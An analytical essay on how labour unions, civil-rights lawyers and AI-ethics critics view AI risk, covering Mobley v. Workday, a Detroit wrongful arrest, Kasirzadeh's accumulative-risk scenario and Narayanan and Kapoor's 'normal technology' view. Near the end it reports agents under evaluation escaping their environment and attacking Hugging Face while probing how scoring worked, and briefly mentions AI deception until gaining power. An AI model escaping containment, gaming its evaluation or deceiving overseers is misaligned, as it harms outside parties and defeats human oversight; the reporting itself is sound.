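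An automated supervisor can do harm without much intelligence, because its power comes from the employer. Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026) reports Shuler's account of a worker who felt ill and got a message from an AI system to carry on or risk dismissal. The worker died, and Shuler blamed the absence of a human being with "common sense". She did not give enough detail to check how far the software caused the death. If her account is right, a more intelligent system might have saved the worker, but so might the rule unions ask for, that only people can threaten dismissal.

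In an AFL-CIO survey of more than 1,200 workers, 95 percent said that humans should make decisions about hiring, firing and pay. 94 percent wanted to know if AI was monitoring them, but only 7 percent said that their employers had disclosed such monitoring. AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler presented the difference between the last two figures as a gap in disclosure, but it probably overstates how much employers conceal. Only about half of the workers said that their employers used AI at all, and employers that don't monitor workers with AI have nothing to disclose.

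### The AFL-CIO and the AI companies

The AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 unions with nearly 15 million members, has to represent unions that gain from AI as well as unions that lose. It has both cooperated with AI companies and campaigned for laws to restrain them.

On 11 December 2023 the AFL-CIO announced a partnership with Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, which Microsoft (2023) described as an open dialogue on workers' needs. The NYC Central Labor Council's *AFL-CIO and Microsoft Announce New Tech-Labor Partnership on AI* lists three goals. Microsoft would share information about AI trends with workers and their leaders, the two sides would bring workers' expertise into the development of the technology, and they would help to shape public policy. Microsoft also agreed to a "neutrality framework" for future organising by the federation's unions and committed to respecting employees'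 right to join one.

The neutrality framework is easier to assess than the three goals, since a union can check whether a manager has campaigned against it but not whether a dialogue has influenced a model. Microsoft also gained a respectable partner, but the federation still sought regulation. In October 2025 it launched a "Workers First" programme, which called for human review of automated decisions, transparency about data collection, and a ban on AI surveillance that penalises workers or helps employers fight unions, according to Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025). "What we are is anti-greed," Shuler said in April 2026, after denying that workers were against technology, according to the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*. She was expressing belief 2, since she blames the people who control the technology for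 its harms.

The main strain within the federation is over data centres. Hsu reported that the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers asked its 900,000 members to lobby against any moratorium on building them. By October 2026, electricians and plumbers had joined OpenAI and the property investor Blackstone in an alliance against such moratoriums. Bomey contrasted these building trades with the Teamsters, a union that includes truck drivers and wants a human "safety operator" in every robotaxi and autonomous truck.

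Delegates debated the matter at the AFL-CIO's convention in June 2026. Shuler summed up the result to Mueller, in *AFL-CIO skeptical of government AI stake*, as "we can have both", meaning protection for communities' water and electricity and jobs for union members. She would not support a moratorium, and she was sceptical of a proposal that AI companies should give the government a share of their equity. On this evidence, the federation is more interested in how employers use AI than in who owns the companies that make it.

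Some union members think their leaders have gone too far in accommodating the AI industry. Arria (2026), in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*, described workers' opposition to union leaders who embrace AI. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) has received $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Futurism's *Unions Attack AI for Menacing Human Jobs*. The AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, wrote in *The Race Around AI* that she was "not calling for a ban on AI", and that the union had set up a national academy to train teachers to use it. Her remarks a few months later suggest that the money has not made the union timid.

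### What union leaders say about extinction

In September 2026 Weingarten said that apocalyptic warnings about rogue AI agents extinguishing humanity "are no longer the stuff of science fiction". VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’* reported the remark and her appeal to policymakers. Earlier, after attending one of Senator Schumer's AI forums, she had spoken more vaguely of "serious concerns for democracy and humankind", according to the AFT. She rejects belief 5, that loss of control is a negligible risk. A determined supporter of belief 6 could point out that some of her union's AI funders issue similar warnings. But people who think talk of extinction serves companies usually say that it diverts lawmakers from regulating them, and Weingarten has repeatedly asked Congress to regulate them.

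Shuler has called AI the biggest threat to working people "of our lifetime", but the dangers she lists are injuries, surveillance, discrimination and unemployment. "It is a right now issue," she said in April 2026. She was answering legislators who think they can wait, though a safety researcher might take the remark as a rebuke to people who worry about the future. She did not compare unemployment with extinction.

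That September, Shuler and Weingarten were both listed as speakers at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 pause letter, organised the event, and Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders used it to demand "a complete ban on artificial superintelligence". Shuler's place on the programme is modest evidence that she does not hold belief 6, since a union leader who considered the institute's warnings a corporate distraction would have had a good reason to stay away. Speakers do not necessarily share their host's opinions, however.

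Union leaders who dismiss the danger of extinction outright are hard to find. This may be because few journalists ask them, or because they gain nothing by quarrelling with people who also want to regulate AI companies. Their use of the word "existential" can also mislead. Steve Zeltzer, who held a small "Stop AI" rally outside a San Francisco hospital in September 2026, told CBS News that workers faced "an existential crisis" and that chatbots were "out of control". He was speaking amid protests over jobs and automated supervision, so he may well have meant the loss of livelihoods. A survey that only counted uses of "existential" would group him with Weingarten.

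### If AI doesn't work, why fear it?

Unions say that AI will replace their members, which suggests that it can do their jobs. Data workers say that AI depends on the hidden labour of badly paid people, which suggests that it can't do much by itself. Koebler (2026) took the title *'A.I. Is African Intelligence'* from a slogan that expresses this second view. The two claims would contradict each other if both were about the abilities of the same machine.

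But hidden labour takes different forms. Someone who labels thousands of street scenes works before the model goes into use, and the finished model may then recognise pedestrians without help. Her labour doesn't prove that the model is weak, just as a teacher's labour doesn't prove that a pupil can't read. She has a claim to fair pay and recognition however well the model works. It is different when a person does the machine's job while it is running. One of the Data Workers' Inquiry's studies, by the Kenyan worker Michael Geoffrey Asia, concerns intimate conversations in which users "think they are talking to a machine". If a person is secretly writing the replies, the advertised product doesn't exist, and belief 3 is true in that case.

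Replacement, for its part, requires less of AI than it first appears. An employer doesn't need software that does a job as well as a person, only software that leaves the firm better off. Let *w* be the wages the employer saves each year, *c* the cost of the software, *h* the pay of the people who correct its mistakes, and *d* the money the employer loses because the service is worse. Replacement pays whenever

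*w* > *c* + *h* + *d*.

Suppose a company has 100 call-centre workers who each cost it $40,000 a year, or $4 million in all, and replaces them with a chatbot that costs $800,000. It also hires 40 people abroad at $5,000 each, or $200,000, to take the calls the chatbot can't handle, and loses $1 million from dissatisfied customers who leave. The company is still $2 million better off. Callers may lose more than that in wasted time and wrong answers, but this calculation leaves out their losses because the company doesn't pay for them.

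In this example, the same transaction involves both hidden and replaced workers. The chatbot does so badly that the company needs 40 people to support it, but the company still eliminates 100 jobs because the new staff earn an eighth of the old wage. Both complaints are true, and neither depends on the chatbot working well. The Hollywood writers' fear of cheap rewrites doesn't depend on the technology working well either, and neither does the nurses' argument that hospitals keep using software that misses what a nurse would notice.

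The argument works best where customers have little choice, such as patients in the only local hospital or benefit claimants. Where they can easily go elsewhere, *d* grows, and a rival that keeps its human staff may win the business. Poor systems are therefore a less convincing explanation for job losses across a whole economy. Shuler warned that AI could displace about 7 percent of American workers within ten years, a figure she took from Goldman Sachs. Bad software might replace some of those workers, but losses on that scale would be much more likely if AI became good at a wide range of work. A union that relies on this forecast can't consistently hold that AI is mostly hype.

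The problem is clearest with self-driving vehicles. Peter Finn, a Teamsters vice-president, told Bomey that robotaxis exist to "get rid of the driver" at the expense of public safety. The companies answer that human drivers kill and injure too many people to justify keeping them once the machines are safer. Crash evidence could settle the safety dispute, and if it favoured the companies, Finn would lose his safety argument. His other argument, that people "get to decide how we want to develop and implement this technology", would hold even if robotaxis drove perfectly.

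The fear of replacement is also largely about the future. Michael Bernick, a former head of California's employment department, told CBS News that recent figures showed no significant overall effect of AI on the state's jobs. Union leaders replied that they did not want to wait for layoffs before asking for laws. Safety researchers argue the same way about loss of control. They forecast a harm that would be hard to undo and call for rules before the evidence is complete. A union leader who accepts this reasoning about jobs can't reject it about loss of control merely because the harm has not happened yet, though she can fairly ask whether the forecast is as good.

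## Civil-rights lawyers and advocates

Lawyers can rarely sue over job losses that may never happen, although unions can demand rules against them. An American federal court will hear a case only if someone has suffered an injury or is about to. In 2013 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) lost a challenge to a surveillance law on this ground, because its clients could show only that they feared the government was intercepting their calls. Someone who fears that a future AI system will escape human control would be in a weaker position, since nobody has built the system yet.

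A lawsuit also needs a defendant and a rule the defendant has broken. If a program wrongly rejects a woman for a flat, she can meet all three conditions without an opinion on AGI, longtermism or the odds of extinction. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) cites two recent decisions as showing that an employer can defeat a discrimination claim without the court deciding whether the employer used AI.

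This group therefore relies on the narrowest beliefs about AI of the five. The courts impose this limit, but the same lawyers can speak freely about the future when they lobby legislators.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

American law recognises two main kinds of discrimination at work. Disparate treatment is intentional, as when a manager refuses to hire women. Disparate impact occurs when an employer can't justify a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group more than others.

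The theory of disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), which the NAACP Legal Defense Fund brought for Black workers at a power plant in North Carolina. To move into the better-paid departments, workers needed a high-school diploma or passing scores on two general tests. These requirements shut out far more Black workers than white ones, and the company had never shown that they predicted who would do the jobs well. The Supreme Court ruled for the workers, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The theory suits software because a program has no motive, and its designers may not know how it treats different groups.

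Suppose 1,000 white people and 200 Black people apply to a company, and its software passes 300 of the white applicants and 42 of the Black applicants on to a recruiter. The selection rates are 30 percent and 21 percent. Four fifths of 30 percent is 24 percent, so the software fails the four-fifths rule. Federal agencies adopted this rule in 1978 as a rough test for disparate impact. To comply, the software would have had to pass 48 Black applicants, six more than it did.

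The rule can mislead because it ignores the number of applicants. If ten people from each group apply and the software selects three from one and two from the other, it fails the test because of a single person. If 10,000 from each group apply and it selects 5,000 and 4,500, the ratio is 90 percent and it passes, although chance would almost never produce so large a gap and 500 people have lost an interview. Courts therefore also consider how likely the gap is to have arisen by chance. In the first example, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more often than not.

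An employer can answer evidence of a disparity by arguing that the rule is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the applicant can reply that another method would have worked as well with less disparity. To rebut the employer's defence, the applicant's lawyer may need a modest version of belief 3, that AI is less capable than companies claim. If the software's scores don't predict who will do the job well, the employer loses its best defence. The lawyer has to prove this about only one product, though, and may think that other AI systems are extremely capable.

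### *Mobley v. Workday*

The best-known test of this theory against AI is a suit against Workday, which sells software employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley filed it in February 2023, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. His lawyers come from a private firm, not a large civil-rights organisation.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, let much of the case go ahead and summarised Mobley's allegations. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday, and every one had rejected him. One job, at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, allegedly required the same qualifications as the contract work he was already doing there. Another company rejected him less than an hour after he applied at 12:55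 in the morning. His résumé gave strong clues to his race and age because it named Morehouse, a historically Black college, and the year he graduated, 1995.

Mobley sued Workday, the vendor, rather than the employers, so he had to show that laws written mainly for employers also covered Workday. He offered three theories. Lin rejected the first, that Workday was an employment agency, because agencies find workers for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself. She accepted the second, that it was the employers' agent, and did not need to decide the third, that it was an indirect employer.

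The agent theory rests on the statutes' definition of an employer, which includes "any agent" of one. Lin reasoned that a company becomes an agent when employers delegate to it a function they would traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants, whether the company does the work with people or software. She distinguished Workday from a spreadsheet maker, which would have no part in the decision if an employer used its product to sort applicants by date of birth and reject everyone over 40.

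She also posed a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sold a tool that screened out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who bought it didn't know. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew. Lin concluded that if the vendor were exempt too, nobody would be liable. Her ruling gives legal form to part of belief 8, that companies must answer for what they build, but only for vendors that help make hiring decisions.

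Mobley used Workday's own advertising as evidence that its software makes hiring decisions. The company's website promised that the software could speed up hiring by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". According to Vinsel's idea of criti-hype, critics who repeat a company's boasts do its marketing for it. Here the boast helped the critic, who insists that the AI has real power over people's lives, and the company has played its product down ever since. "Workday’s AI recruiting tools don’t make hiring decisions," a spokesperson said in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*.

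Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but kept the claims of disparate impact based on race, age and disability. Mobley had no statistics on other applicants, so she relied on the number and timing of his rejections and his allegation that Workday had trained its software on biased data. How much a hundred rejections prove depends on how hard the jobs were to get. If a qualified applicant had a 5 percent chance of passing each company's first screening, and the results were independent, he would fail all hundred about 0.6 percent of the time. At 2 percent, he would fail them all about 13 percent of the time. A rejection in the middle of the night suggests that software made the decision, but it doesn't show which trait affected the result. At that stage, though, Lin had to assume that the facts Mobley alleged were true and decide only whether they made his claim plausible.

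In May 2025 Lin let the age claim against Workday go ahead provisionally as a collective action, in which people in a similar position receive notice of the case and choose whether to join. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), she reasoned that the applicants' claims would "rise and fall together" because they had allegedly all faced the same system. Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice" (quoted in People of Color in Tech, 2026). More than 15,000 people have joined.

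Workday then argued that federal age-discrimination law protects employees but not job applicants against disparate impact. HR Dive reported that two federal appeals courts, neither with authority over California, had already reached that conclusion. The AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of an organisation for older Americans, asked to file a brief supporting the applicants, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026). Lin sided with the applicants in March 2026 and in July refused to let Workday appeal immediately, but a higher court could still overrule her.

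In June she also let the plaintiffs sue under California law, even on behalf of applicants elsewhere, because Workday had not disputed that it designed and ran the tools in California. Jill Hughes, one of the four named plaintiffs, has asthma and has survived cancer. She can now argue that the software discriminated against her through signs of illness, such as patterns of medical leave. Software could do this without any record of a diagnosis, so a vendor may sincerely say that its product ignores disability and be wrong.

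The dispute in late 2026 is about whether the applicants can sue together. In September they asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective as well. It described itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Three features are at issue. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another scores how well an application fits the job, and the third searches for past applicants worth reconsidering. Workday says that two different companies built them, they were trained on different data, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to use them. As lawyers at a firm that advises employers explained in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the plaintiffs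 answer that the same screening logic ran across all the customers, so a court can decide once whether it discriminates.

If Workday wins this argument, the people who joined the age claim could still sue individually, but few would find it worth the cost. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reported that Lin will hold a hearing on the classes in March and had not yet ruled on the collective. Workday denies discriminating and says it tests its products for bias, and no court has decided whether they are biased.

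Private lawsuits matter more now that the federal government has withdrawn from this kind of case. In 2024 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces these laws, filed a brief supporting Mobley. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported that the agency later deleted its guidance on bias in hiring software, and that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcement. The order doesn't repeal the statutes, so applicants can still sue under them.

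### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

Mobley needs evidence about thousands of strangers to prove his case, whereas Robert Williams needed evidence about only one arrest. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Williams, a Black man, outside his home and in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Face-recognition software had matched a still from the shop's security video to an old driver's licence photograph of him. A security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft then picked him out of a set of photographs. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody, although by his account detectives said while questioning him that the computer had got it wrong. He went home on a personal bond, a promise to appear in court, and prosecutors dropped the case about two weeks later.

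The ACLU helped to represent him in a lawsuit against the city, not the software's maker. His main claim, that the police had arrested him without good enough evidence, did not depend on the software's average accuracy. *Gender Shades* had made the public aware of errors on darker faces, but even very accurate software can produce false matches. If it wrongly matches one innocent face in a million, a search of ten million licence photographs should produce about ten false matches. Even if the software also finds the thief, any one match has only about a one-in-eleven chance of being him.

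Showing the match to a witness adds less than it appears to, because the software has already chosen someone who looks like the thief. A witness who knows the thief only from the video is likely to choose the same person, so the two pieces of evidence can share the same error.

In the settlement of June 2024, Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone on the basis of a face-recognition match alone, or put a matched person in a photo line-up without independent evidence linking them to the crime. The city also agreed to review earlier cases in which it had used the software to obtain arrest warrants.

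### What the main organisations ask for

Besides the ACLU and the Legal Defense Fund, two national organisations are prominent in this work. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law brings private lawyers into civil-rights cases, and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights is a coalition that lobbies for more than 200 groups.

Much of their work on AI concerns systems already in use. In March 2025 the ACLU and its partners filed a complaint with the EEOC and Colorado's civil-rights agency on behalf of a Deaf Indigenous woman. Her employer, Intuit, had refused her a promotion after an automated video interview run by HireVue. Both companies disputed the complaint. The Lawyers' Committee published a model bill on discrimination by algorithms in December 2023. The following year, Senator Ed Markey introduced the AI Civil Rights Act, which the Lawyers' Committee and the Leadership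 Conference backed. Markey's bill would require independent auditors to check algorithms that affect decisions about jobs, housing or credit, before and after companies deploy them.

Many safety researchers also want independent testing before release, but they worry about dangerous abilities that nobody has noticed in a model, while the civil-rights groups worry about tenants whom a program turns away and who never learn why. Auditors would need different skills for each job, though perhaps similar legal powers.

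These complaints and bills show strong support for belief 8 and, in practice, for belief 1, that present harms come first. They don't show whether their drafters expect AI to escape human control, or what they think of government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. The civil-rights agenda also includes its own idea of safety. The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House published in 2022 and civil-rights groups welcomed, began with a right to "safe and effective systems", meaning systems that have been tested, are still monitored and can be withdrawn.

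Lawyers also have a tactical reason to avoid discussing human extinction. A lawyer can consistently argue that a hiring program is unreliable and warn that later systems could overpower humanity, but the vendor's lawyers could read both statements to a jury to make her seem inconsistent.

### Speech, privacy and bans

Civil-rights advocates agree that companies and governments must answer for their AI systems, but some ways of controlling AI threaten other rights the advocates defend. The ACLU has warned that laws against political deepfakes can punish satire and parody. A law against publishing the parameters of a dangerous AI model could raise a similar free-speech question. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a military technology and limited the publication of encryption code. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that these limits violated free speech, but the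 court later withdrew the ruling.

The free-speech argument can also help the companies that advocates are suing. When the ACLU sued Clearview AI in 2020 for collecting people's faces from the internet without consent, Clearview argued that the First Amendment protected this. The ACLU replied that taking a faceprint is an act, like taking a fingerprint, and not speech. Because it also defends people who publish code, the ACLU has to keep explaining how it distinguishes the two. The judge let the case continue, and in a 2022 settlement Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses.

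Privacy causes a different difficulty. The 2023 pause letter asked governments to track large pools of computing power. To do this thoroughly, a government might require cloud companies to identify their customers and report what they were doing. Advocates who challenge surveillance would want to know who else could read those reports. Even audits for discrimination need sensitive information, because comparing selection rates by race requires knowing or estimating the applicants' race. This has already led to a dispute over evidence in the Workday case. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* reported that the court made the company hand over its workforce reports to the government, but described the ruling as a guide to protecting data from bias tests.

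Advocates also disagree about whether to regulate police face recognition or ban it. The ACLU of Northern California campaigned for the ban that San Francisco adopted in 2019, and the national organisation has called for police to stop using the technology. Yet the settlement the ACLU reached for Williams lets Detroit's police keep using it under rules.

Supporters of a ban can use Williams's own case as evidence, because the detectives ignored a warning, on the report that named him, that a match was only a lead and not grounds for arrest. They can also argue that rules aimed at errors will lose their purpose as the software improves, while the power to identify everyone at a demonstration will grow. Supporters of rules can answer that Detroit was unlikely to give up the technology, and that a court can enforce the settlement but could not have enforced a warning on a report. The review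 of old cases, which a ban on future use would not have required, may also find other people whom the police arrested by mistake.

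## Critics who accept part of the case for catastrophic risk

Some advocates want to ban police face recognition and others want rules for it, but both groups agree that it does harm. Similarly, a critic of AI safety may fear a catastrophe and object only to how safety researchers describe it or to the laws they propose.

The distraction claim, for example, contains no estimate of the danger. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) used articles and interviews to reconstruct it as a formal argument. Its premises list effects that critics blame on talk of existential risk, including more investment in AI and the dominance of technology executives in policy debates. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, reject the argument, partly because they know of no evidence that such talk caused the investment.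 They suggest that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation.

Critics often combine the complaint that catastrophic risk takes attention from present problems with an estimate of how likely it is. This hides the difference between the two claims, either of which could be true without the other. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute (not the Margaret Mitchell who replied to the pause letter) told El País in 2024 that the destruction of humanity by AI was "very unlikely and speculative" and, in the same answer, that the idea took attention away from things that matter now.

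Swoboda and colleagues also distinguish two routes to extinction. People might misuse AI or have accidents with it, or an AI system might pursue goals that conflict with human interests and escape control. The argument about escape usually assumes AGI or a more capable system, but the argument about misuse does not. Researchers have already shown that a program designed to find medicines could generate thousands of potential chemical weapons instead.

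### Ordinary harms that add up to a collapse

In the usual picture, an AI catastrophe is a single event. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system abruptly causes human extinction or an irreversible decline in humanity's potential. She contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

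In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to warn about AI, told CNN that his worries were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he said were not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh thinks harms like those Gebru describes could become existentially serious by accumulating, much as individually minor greenhouse gas emissions add up to climate change. AI ethics researchers already study most of these smaller harms.

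She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, when AI agents run much of daily life and even refrigerators exchange data. Five conditions have developed by then:

- Manipulation: deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible.
- Insecurity: criminals link hacked household devices into networks that attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens, and people can't tell real documents from fakes.
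- Surveillance and loss of trust: democracies watch their citizens much as authoritarian states do, and people censor themselves.
- Economic instability: automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth, and rival American and Chinese blocs have split the world economy.
- Violations of rights: AI systems profile and discriminate against people, and nobody answers for it.

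In this scenario, none of these problems ends civilisation by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Blackouts stop essential services, and financial markets, which AI had already made unstable, collapse. People riot, and governments struggle to restore order because years of disinformation have divided the public. AI errors that used to be tolerable get worse in the turmoil and spread to hospitals and communication networks. Each country is too busy with its own crisis to help the others, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

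In this argument, the weakening of society matters more than the blackout. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a blackout has a 5 percent chance of happening each year. If a healthy society recovers from 999 in 1,000 blackouts, its risk of collapse is 0.005 percent a year, or about 0.25 percent over fifty years. If AI damages its institutions so that it recovers from only nine in ten, the risk rises to 0.5 percent a year, or about 22 percent over fifty years. AI would then have made collapse within fifty years nearly ninety times as likely, even though blackouts were no more common.

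The scenario illustrates the hypothesis but doesn't test it. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance can bring down a fragile society, but the trigger in her scenario is a coordinated attack on three continents, which would do enormous damage even to a healthy one. She also has to explain why the collapse would be permanent, since people rebuilt after past civilisations fell. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. But most of those economies recovered within a few years, partly because countries could trade with one another and buy vaccines.

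Kasirzadeh counts an unrecoverable decline as existential, whereas Swoboda and colleagues would mostly reserve the word for extinction. By their standard, her scenario qualifies only if the wars kill everyone.

She accepts that superintelligence could call for central control similar to that for nuclear weapons, with international monitoring and emergency plans. She would add regulators for separate sectors that share data about harms that reinforce one another, as financial regulators do when they watch for systemic risk. She rejects treating social harms as a separate and lesser category, and wants safety researchers to give them equal attention. On this evidence, she disputes the field's usual picture of danger but does not reject the field itself.

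Other critics have reason to be wary of Kasirzadeh's argument. She doesn't claim that present harms matter only as steps towards collapse, but a funder who adopted her view might choose which harms to address on that basis. Wrongful arrests that did not make collapse more likely would then count for less, although Robert Williams's 30 hours in custody were wrong whether or not a catastrophe follows.

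A safety researcher could object that the machines in her scenario are too passive. They can take 40 percent of jobs and maintain and improve themselves, yet people do most of the deliberate damage. If systems that capable had goals of their own, they might not wait for society to weaken. Her scenario does not address this objection, but her proposal for central control partly does.

### Misuse without superintelligence

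Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both signed the FAccT statement, accept that people could do great damage with AI but doubt much of the rest of the safety argument. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity, which took decades to change the economy because factories had to reorganise around it. They consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent, a view close to belief 4, that AGI is impossible or an incoherent goal.

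Narayanan and Kapoor take misuse seriously, but don't think developers can prevent it by training models to refuse harmful requests. A criminal who wants an office worker's password might ask a model to find personal details in public profiles and to write a persuasive email. Neither request is harmful in itself, and the model has no information about how the results will be used. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rely mainly on protecting the target, through email filters, browsers that block malicious sites and staff training. For biological weapons, they would concentrate on screening purchases of dangerous materials.

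Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does enormous harm by pursuing goals that nobody intended, a "speculative" risk. They use the word in an unusual sense, to mean that the true risk may be zero and that research may show whether it is. They think the risk resembles that from the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or not, and further measurements settled the matter. Nuclear war is different, because no measurement today can tell us whether it will happen. A speculative risk in this sense need not be negligible, so the word alone doesn't commit them to belief 5.

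Narayanan and Kapoor do have reasons to expect little danger. They argue that if a company told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it broke traffic laws on the way, the company would redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. Safety researchers reply that a more intelligent system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine the inside of a model and use AI to detect deception.

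Narayanan and Kapoor think the defences against misuse would also protect people from a misaligned system. They group these defences under resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and keep working. Resilience includes early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, a free press and help for defenders who want to use AI. They consider these measures worth having however AI develops. They also favour competition and openly released models, though they admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to control.

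They oppose non-proliferation, the attempt to confine powerful AI to a few companies through licences or bans on open models, because many organisations already know how to build capable models and the cost of doing so keeps falling. A society that relied on keeping models secret would be badly prepared if one leaked.

In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan conceded more about the near future. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their account of AI's slow effect on jobs but thought its dangers justified drastic regulation. They explained that slow adoption doesn't protect against attackers, because a criminal can use a new tool without reorganising an office. In 2025 they had written that automated searches for security flaws tend to help defenders more than attackers.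 Now they wrote that AI might upset this balance, as early computer viruses and worms did for a time, and that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk. They allowed that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, but estimated that openly available models were only months behind the best.

A day later Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's claim that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Writing in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after Kapoor and Narayanan's essay, they objected that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither it nor the code. But they accepted that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

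Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, surveillance and worse working conditions matter far more than takeover. They compare this shift of emphasis to Kasirzadeh's, but add that her scenario relies heavily on cyberattackers, whereas they worry about "the current path of capitalism", which they don't expect to pose an existential risk. A reviewer for Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

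But critics who believe that companies must answer for what they build (8) can object that resilience excuses them. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience "does not impose costs on AI companies", but hospitals that need better security, or taxpayers, must then pay for it. Kapoor and Narayanan do hold developers and deployers mainly responsible for accidents, though not for misuse. Their concession about attackers also helps advocates of licensing. They admit that the American government has done little to build resilience, so a reader who fears a cyberattack soon may prefer a restriction that the president can order quickly.

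Objections from the safety side focus on autonomy. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes six of the essay's claims, including that people can control AI without aligning it and that policymakers can give speculative risks low priority. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens says the essay remains popular mainly because people want it to be true, which may be right but isn't evidence about AI.

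An incident in July 2026 is better evidence. *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) describes how agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their controlled environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a system with such a narrow view of its task would fail early tests and never reach an important position. These agents did fail a test, but they harmed an outside company in the process, although nobody had deployed them.

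The incident also gives some support to the case for resilience, because Hugging Face's defences detected something that OpenAI's had missed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out.

### Unreliable AI in weapons and power stations

Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay, but it is a main subject for researchers at the AI Now Institute in New York, who fear machines that make mistakes. A machine doesn't need to be intelligent to cause a disaster if people trust it where they shouldn't. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

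In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaif, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that the debate about AI and weapons had concentrated on whether a model could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Meanwhile, armed forces were already using AI for surveillance and targeting, where errors can kill civilians and escalate a conflict. The three thought commercial models added further dangers, because an enemy could tamper with the public data used to train them or extract personal information from them to find targets. They suggested that keeping commercial models and personal data out of military systems might be necessary.

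Khlaif has worked on the safety of software for nuclear plants, where the standards of proof are very different from a chatbot maker's. Suppose a component must fail less than once in a million uses. If it fails with probability *p* each time, it works *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so a tester needs about 3 million uses without a failure to be 95 percent confident that *p* is below one in a million. The tests must also resemble real use, and nobody can list in advance everything a language model might encounter in a war. A good score on a few thousand benchmark questions is very weak evidence by comparison.

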